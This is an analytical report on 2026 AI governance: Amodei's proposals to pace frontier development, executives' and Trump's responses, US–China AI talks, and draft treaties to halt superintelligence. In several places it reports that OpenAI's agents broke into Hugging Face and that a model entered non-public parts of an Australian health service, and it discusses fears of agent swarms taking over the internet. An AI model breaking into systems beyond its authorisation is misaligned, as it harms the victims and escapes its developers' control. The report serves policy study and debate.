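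### The case for pacing

By September some of Amodei's employees wanted him to go further. Staff of AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, as saying that the letter's existence gave him "a lot of hope for humanity's survival". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, then resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly of catastrophe. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he used the letter's title as the name of his goal and linked the phrase to the letter's website. This is good evidence that employees influenced at least how he presented his plan.

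In January Amodei had thought a substantial slowdown impossible, but now he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Coxon gave much the same estimate in a BBC interview, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

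Amodei also explained why he had not supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. He argued that researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he thought studying them to prevent later misbehaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

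His first step was to have outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company kept its promises during training as well as before release. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. American competition law might forbid competitors to agree on such limits, so he wanted the government to permit these agreements.

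The last step was agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the options from easiest to hardest. Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might also agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder. Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He also mentioned a worldwide pause, which he thought unlikely.

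### What the other executives agreed to

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. He welcomed federal safety standards but said his company need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India. This is a large qualification because Amodei was worried about what models do inside the companies that build them, and a company that only delays a public release can still use its new model to build the next one.

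*The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed evaluators and "deliberate pacing" but warned against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies. Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong incentives to make AI safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, thought Amodei had asked for far too little and wanted an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium.

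Altman's quick agreement about evaluators fits Amodei's theory of how Anthropic influences other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may explain why competitors match a commitment that requires little of them and helps them hire, but it gives less reason to expect them to match one that would put them months behind.

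The advocates also went to legislators and diplomats. Geoffrey Hinton, who runs no AI company, briefed members of Congress. Jack Clark had addressed the UN Security Council for Anthropic in 2023, and on 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei told the Council that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. The Council includes both governments whose agreement Amodei needed, but a year earlier the United States had told members that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

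### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Within three days of the September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. Axios reported that he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

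Trump thought the companies were asking for rules that would ruin them, which does not fit well with his adviser David Sacks's 2025 accusation that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture. Rules can favour one company and ruin another, but both men had the leading developers in mind. The New Indian Express notes that the economist George Stigler answered Trump's question half a century ago, when he argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit.

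Altman apparently tried to flatter Trump. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded indirectly by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Companies can break it without legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

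The accord is the best evidence that Amodei's essay influenced Washington. He had access, the accord came 17 days after he proposed permanent outside evaluators, and he later wrote that it advocated similar steps, though he has an interest in believing that. But outside auditing is not a distinctive idea, and OpenAI had just paused work on its most capable models after further incidents, which gave the White House another reason to act. The accord also includes nothing like the limits he proposed on the rate of progress. Trump accepted the part of the plan that required no legislation and did not slow anyone down. Biden had similarly accepted voluntary testing in 2023, when Altman wanted licences.

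### The essays of 30 November

After the midterm elections made a safety law more likely, Amodei published an outline for one. He wanted developers to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would be compulsory. The government could temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In June he had asked only that the government be able to block a model's release.

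He also wanted a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor. The delay would limit recursive self-improvement without anyone having to measure its speed, because an evaluator inside the company could check when a model was finished and when staff began using it for research. Someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger the wait.

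Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

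Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei objects partly because authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and a verified treaty would remove that objection. But he also argues that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and those arguments would apply even if China stopped too. An advocate who relied on Amodei to promote a treaty would need to know which objection matters most to him.

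Mowshowitz also reports that companies have protected their trade secrets by not giving evaluators everything employees can see. If an American company will not show an American evaluator everything, Chinese inspectors could expect to see much less.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control an AI they could no longer understand, even if it had exactly the aims its makers intended. They therefore wanted to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and to raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with proof that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

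They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, along with other tests. OpenAI promised to publish its own scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot check the scores, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard.

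Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They leave the standards to developers and give governments no particular role, whereas Amodei wants a law. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said it was not a natural position for him. The proposal returns to the idea of limiting AI's capabilities, but without the licensing agency and international inspectorate he had asked for in 2023.

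| Date in 2026 | Who | Request | Made to | Did it need China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei | Transparency laws and tighter chip controls | US government | No |
| June | Amodei | Compulsory testing and a power to block releases | US government | No |
| June | Amodei | A coalition of democracies that shares chips and denies them to adversaries | Trump and allied governments | No |
| September | Amodei | Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies and governments | No |
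| September | Amodei | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with government help | No |
| September | Amodei | Bans on dangerous uses, shared testing or a speed limit | US, allied and authoritarian governments | Yes |
| September | Krueger | An indefinite moratorium on frontier AI | All governments | Yes |
| November | Amodei | A power to halt development, a 60 to 90 day wait and three export-control bills | Congress | No |
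| November | Altman and Brockman | Limits on how far AI exceeds human ability | Frontier developers | Yes, if the limit is to cover every developer |

Most of these requests concerned domestic regulation or export controls. Amodei described his international proposals in much less detail than his domestic ones, and his November outline was for an American law.

### Seeking agreement while denying chips

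The three export bills that Amodei supported in November would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI backed them too. Amodei also applauded Trump's new incident hotline with Beijing and wanted more cooperation on safety, which he sees as consistent with supporting the bills.

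He argues that if American companies slowed down alone while only slightly ahead, Chinese developers could overtake them, and he regards a Chinese lead as a grave threat to the United States and the world. In his view, denying China chips would widen the American lead, which would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. In the September essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wrote that a large lead would give democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

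This is a good argument for a slowdown among democracies because it does not depend on trusting Beijing, but it is less convincing as preparation for an agreement with China. China would be negotiating limits on the speed of AI development with a country that was also trying to keep it behind, and it could reasonably suspect that the limits were meant to do the same.

Officials at China's commerce ministry almost immediately took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry treated a private citizen's essay as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained to the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to increase the American advantage.

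Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One state acts to make itself safer, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei's earlier writing gives Beijing reason to worry. In 2025 he hoped that using AI to build AI would make an American lead permanent, and in 2026 he proposed that both countries restrain that process.

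A game-theory paper by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, makes the objection more precise by modeling a race between a leader and a laggard. The result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Depending on the conditions, both pause, both race, or both would like to pause but neither trusts the other. In a fourth case, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up.

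Amodei seems to think the two countries are in the fourth case. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Evidence that could alarm Beijing would then be more useful than export controls. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials treated loss of control as almost theoretical. Yet The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs about chips in the September essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with China. Amodei could answer that a country without enough chips cannot catch up during a pause, however much it wants to, and that nobody can be sure of frightening the Chinese leadership.

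Western governments restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 and kept doing so while Washington negotiated SALT and the ABM Treaty, so export controls do not rule out arms control. But by 1972 Moscow had more land-based long-range missiles than Washington, and SALT did not require Moscow to accept second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will refuse any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten to restrict trade in order to obtain a mutual slowdown.

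Salib's version would give China a reason to negotiate, because China could avoid the restrictions by agreeing to slow down. The bills Amodei supports offer China nothing in return for slowing down, and a president could not easily trade away a ban that Congress wrote into law. The Blackwell ban is somewhat more flexible because it is limited to 18 months. China could also join the coalition Amodei described in June, but only by giving up AI-powered repression, which its government is unlikely to consider.

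Amodei's language may be another obstacle. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose. But Amodei also has to consider American legislators, who might ignore a proposal for talks from someone who seemed soft on China. In his CBS interview that September, Amodei called the possibility that China would refuse to slow down the "hardest dilemma".

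### Share offerings and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position benefits if everyone slows down together, because its competitors then have less chance to overtake it. Amodei's explanation of why a pause made no sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind, is convenient for the same reason. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but thinks the industry should not police itself. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

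Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial offering in history. The timing of the September essay is consistent with either advertising or sincere concern. Critics can read the essay as promoting a product powerful enough to threaten the world. But a company selling shares does not normally ask the government for more power over its main product, and some investors must have found the idea alarming.

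What the companies gave up is more informative. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced the delay 11 days after the listing, and Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 percent that day. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but investors evidently did not consider it a disaster. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and later that its pause had a "real competitive cost", though it did not say how large. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so it also had legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. Anthropic had been responsible for less serious incidents, but said that none had prompted its delay. If that is true, the delay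 is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pause.

*America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a conservative opinion article in The Blaze, repeats the charge that regulation protects large companies from new ones. Regulation often does this, but Anthropic's June framework would exempt any company below its thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending. Amodei also opposes using federal law to override most stricter state laws or to protect companies from lawsuits. A firm that only wanted lenient federal rules would probably have asked for both.

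The Blaze article gives another reason for doubt. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over fears of fake news and spam, and the model later proved fairly harmless. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence now, but the fears about GPT-2 were predictions, while Amodei's case in 2026 rests partly on what AI agents had already done.

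Journalists who know the companies tend to think their leaders believe what they say. After Sacks's accusation, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He also cites the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks their sincerity makes the company worse, because its good intentions make it seem acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI.

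Amodei's beliefs and his company's interests coincide most closely on export controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Fewer chips for China would weaken those models, whether or not Beijing ever agreed to slow down. Amodei supported export controls long before the share offering, and he could sincerely believe in them and also profit from them. But Chinese officials have an obvious reason to doubt any joint restraint he proposes.

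## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026, and why

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and both published texts saying so. In November Trump announced "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI. The evidence for the November results is mostly what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

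### Beijing in May

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers Iran, North Korea, aircraft, farm goods and rare earths, and announces a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment. It does not mention AI. Trump and Bessent told reporters that month that the two countries might work together on AI, but published nothing about it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, claimed that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments.

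By July officials were planning those talks. Reuters first reported the plan on 21 July, and Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted a meeting because China was gaining ground (Asia Times, 2026). A few days earlier Beijing had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai.

### Washington in September

Bessent's team met Chinese economic officials in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. They discussed AI during their trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) calls the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had met in Geneva under Biden.

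After the summit each government published its own version of the results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The versions match almost word for word, and both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. One difference is the timing of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

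The other difference is the name of the technology. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", or SI, and said the leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese wrote "AI". Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said China "respects the phrase used by the US side", which does not commit China to using it. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that day.

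Negotiators of a binding agreement would have to define "superintelligence." Researchers use the word for a system that would far exceed people in nearly all intellectual work, so a ban on building one would not affect existing products. Trump's use of the word also covers ordinary chatbots, so a ban based on his meaning would restrict them too.

The US and Chinese militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Xinhua lists the memorandum separately from the AI agreement and does not connect the two.

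The two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* paraphrases Xi as saying at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", probably a reference to American chip controls. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington had rejected international control of AI a year before. Trump wrote on social media before the talks that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

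### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing's public summary of the September agreement did not list those subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

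Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. Afterwards Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. In Washington on 20 November he called the guardrails "joint" and joked that super intelligence might be "too super", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

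Bessent was more specific on CNBC that day, but he described the military understanding in three different ways, all quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

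The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the last would allow one as long as an officer had launched the operation. The last version would also require almost no change, since no army is known to let software start a major operation. Under any of the three versions, the understanding goes beyond the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Beijing has confirmed less than this. According to The Straits Times, China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI and draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that, in the Chinese communiqué, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Rediff (2026) prints a similar sentence from Xinhua next to Bessent's account. Xi's sentence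 is compatible with that account, but it does not mention military decisions or use Trump's word "guardrails".

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange they had promised for November. According to EconoTimes, they had not announced a date two days before the summit. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting itself would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count that meeting as the exchange.

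A fourth meeting was expected in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials would have to negotiate "night and day" before then to stop further American export controls. That agenda is about chips and minerals, and nobody has said publicly that the leaders will define the guardrails in Miami.

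| Result | Evidence | Place on the scale from dialogue to treaty | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible cooperation on limits (May) | Remarks by Trump and Bessent | Below a dialogue | Everything |
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments' texts | Dialogue | Agenda and participants |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments' texts | Confidence-building measure, once it works | What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens next |
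| Memorandum on military crises (September) | Xinhua and CBS News | Confidence-building measure, once the militaries sign it | Whether it covers AI |
| People involved in major military operations (November) | Bessent, with a more general sentence from Xi | A spoken commitment, weaker than a political declaration | What "major" and "involved" mean |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump | A stated intention to agree on something | Everything |

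None of these results is a treaty or an executive agreement, and none limits AI development or lets either country check what the other is doing.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most practical of the results, but it has gaps. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites or other online systems in the other. Before either government could send a warning, it would have to hear about the break-in from the company responsible. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

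A treaty with China thus depends partly on the kind of domestic regulation Amodei and others have asked for, but they did not write their proposals with a treaty in mind. Anthropic's June framework would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident, while a warning meant to stop the other side from retaliating would have to arrive within hours.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks leaders should speak to each other quickly if either kind affected nuclear command systems. But the government receiving the call may be unable to tell which kind has occurred, and a government that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that if AI agents got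 into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that no attack was under way.

The warning would need supporting evidence, such as records of what the agents did. But those records would also show what the model can do and how its developer lost control of it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. It also depends on each side answering the other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary.

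Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, doubts that much more is possible. He says neither country wants to stop racing, because the United States leads and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

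A modest proposal was available. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, suggested five results for September:

1. an emergency channel for AI;
2. an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
3. a working group on how each country could pace development;
4. a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control;
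5. a joint statement by the presidents about the danger of losing control.

The two governments agreed to create the first. They also set a month for more talks, which is a small part of the third, but did not say the talks would cover pacing. The other three did not appear in the September texts.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers have worked out in some detail what a real limit would require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods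 would cause human extinction.

The treaty measures training by the number of computing operations it takes. Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and could train freely below that. The 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling is a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report, and a tenth of the one in Anthropic's June framework. DeepSeek used about four times as much computing as the ceiling allows to train R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. People could continue to use existing models.

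To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informers, and factories would account for new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check that the owners were running approved models, not training new ones. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each superpower would assume the other was hiding chips.

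Counting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The treaty's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so in a little over four years a developer could train a model that is forbidden today with too little computing to be monitored. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods. Governments would check compliance by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research and by protecting whistleblowers.

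The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council and pressure countries that stayed out, first with export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, by disrupting their projects in other ways. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the two countries stopped, they would gain perhaps a couple of years.

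The treaty's proponents accept that it has major drawbacks. Washington would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a government that tracks researchers and chips could abuse those powers. But they argue that superintelligence controlled by one company or state would be a worse threat to freedom, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies unusual measures. Readers who think the chance is much smaller, or that a shorter pause would be enough, will find the drawbacks too great. The proponents also concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty, so they describe stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency. The 2026 results would fall at the very start of those stages.

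### The hardwired pause

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, describe a different method, which their research group calls a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, for example by building a model's structure and numerical values permanently into the circuits. As old chips wore out or were withdrawn, the world would lose the ability to train larger models but could still use the ones it had. Scientists could keep some training chips in internationally supervised centres.

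The proposal relies on the fact that few companies make chipmaking equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Moving one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so the machines are hard to smuggle. ASML depends on one German company for mirrors. The professors say that anyone trying to train a model far beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that they were doing something else. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

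This would avoid the most intrusive part of the other plan, because inspectors would not have to watch what a chip was doing if it was physically unable to train a new model. But somebody would still have to count the existing training chips, and the professors say that without a good enough count, countries might not keep to the pause. They also warn that companies whose models were approved could become monopolists.

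They argue that the two countries would not cheat because states deal with each other repeatedly. In the standard version of this argument, a government compares what it gains by cheating once with the future benefits it loses when the agreement collapses. Suppose it values each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's. The future benefits then add up to nine times one year's worth (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on), so cheating has to be worth more than nine years of cooperation. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, the figure falls to four and a half years.

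The argument is sound for tariffs or missiles but weaker for superintelligence. If the first country to build it could dominate the others, they could not punish it later. But a leader who believed the system might escape his own control would see much less to gain from building it. The pause therefore depends partly on whether governments believe the warnings about losing control, and in Geneva in 2024 the Chinese officials did not seem to believe them.

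Both blueprints also depend on a concession China has not offered. A halt to making training chips would end China's effort to build its own supply while it is still, in Bessent's words, "probably many years behind". Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### How much Trump changed his mind

In September Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China and refused to slow the industry. Eight weeks after the Washington summit, he announced guardrails. His position changed less than this suggests, because he had already accepted the dialogue and the channel in September. He also still opposed global rules at the Shenzhen summit, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

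Trump's government had also been restraining AI companies at home. The Center for American Progress says the government ran what amounted to a secret licensing system. It says officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually. The think tank usually opposes Trump, but it gave him credit for acting. If its account is right, his September speeches were a poor guide to his policy, and in November he was publicly admitting to what his officials already did.

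### Applying the four tests

Amodei had spoken to Trump in France in June, and he and Altman briefed the Security Council during the week of Xi's visit. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wanted to sell more chips to China, attended the Beijing and Washington summits. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip exports.

Little of what Trump and Xi agreed resembles what the executives had proposed. The guardrails are undefined, so nobody can compare them with the executives' proposals. The understanding on military decisions is closer to existing Pentagon policy and the 2024 pledge than to anything in Amodei's essays, and in June he had proposed no international limit on autonomous weapons. The closest match is Bessent's plan to discuss testing models before release, because an essay by Amodei had listed such testing among the things governments might agree on. However,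 at the start of September, before that essay was published, Chinese state television had suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress says that observers widely saw the broadcast as setting out China's conditions for the talks.

The appeals could have influenced the November announcement, but they came too late to affect the decision to hold a dialogue, which officials were planning by July. Trump first responded to the September essay by refusing, and several other things happened before he softened his position.

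Incidents with AI agents are a better explanation for the channel. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health service in June. A channel for reporting incidents is an obvious response to such events, and Bessent listed uncontrollable agents among the subjects for the dialogue. The incidents probably did not start the dialogue itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and Reuters described the planned talks the next day. No one can fully separate the effect of the incidents from that of the appeals, because executives used the incidents as their main evidence.

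Events at home came closer to the November announcement. KJZZ reports that Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director because of growing technology outages in the United States, and that midterm voters of both parties had opposed the unrestricted building of data centres. Either the outages or the voters' opposition could have made guardrails more attractive to him. But KJZZ does not say that AI caused the outages or that Trump connected them with his talks in Shenzhen, and in the same press conference he urged communities to accept more data centres.

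Trade tensions gave both leaders a reason to announce some kind of agreement. Their tariff truce was due to expire in January, Washington had just tightened its chip controls, and Beijing was threatening to respond. A vague promise on AI required nothing of either side and made the meeting look productive. This can explain why they reached an agreement about AI, but not why it concerned human control.

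Xi's words are the most likely source of that idea. Before the Washington summit, he asked for AI to stay "always under human control" at the launch of a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and he repeated the phrase at the White House and in Shenzhen. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected to discuss keeping human judgment in command, which China had already requested. Bessent's later account of the military understanding is narrower than Xi's phrase. It covers only "major" operations, which suits a government that wants to keep its autonomous weapons.

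Bessent's work is the best documented. He led the September talks and, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), focused on the channel. He described the November agenda nine days in advance. He was not obviously persuaded by the executives' cause. On 8 September he said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". His reason for talking to Beijing in May had been that American companies were winning, not that AI might cause human extinction. Chan similarly thinks that confidence in the American lead gave Trump room to approve the talks.

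The published record therefore suggests that officials on both sides prepared the dialogue, the incidents helped to shape the channel, and Xi supplied the language about human control. It does not explain why Trump began to speak of guardrails. No released document shows an American official citing an executive's essay, the outages or the election as a reason. Though this is still a guess, the executives may have made him more willing to use the word, especially after several of them signed his accord in September.

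## Voters, legislators and campaign money, 2023 to 2026

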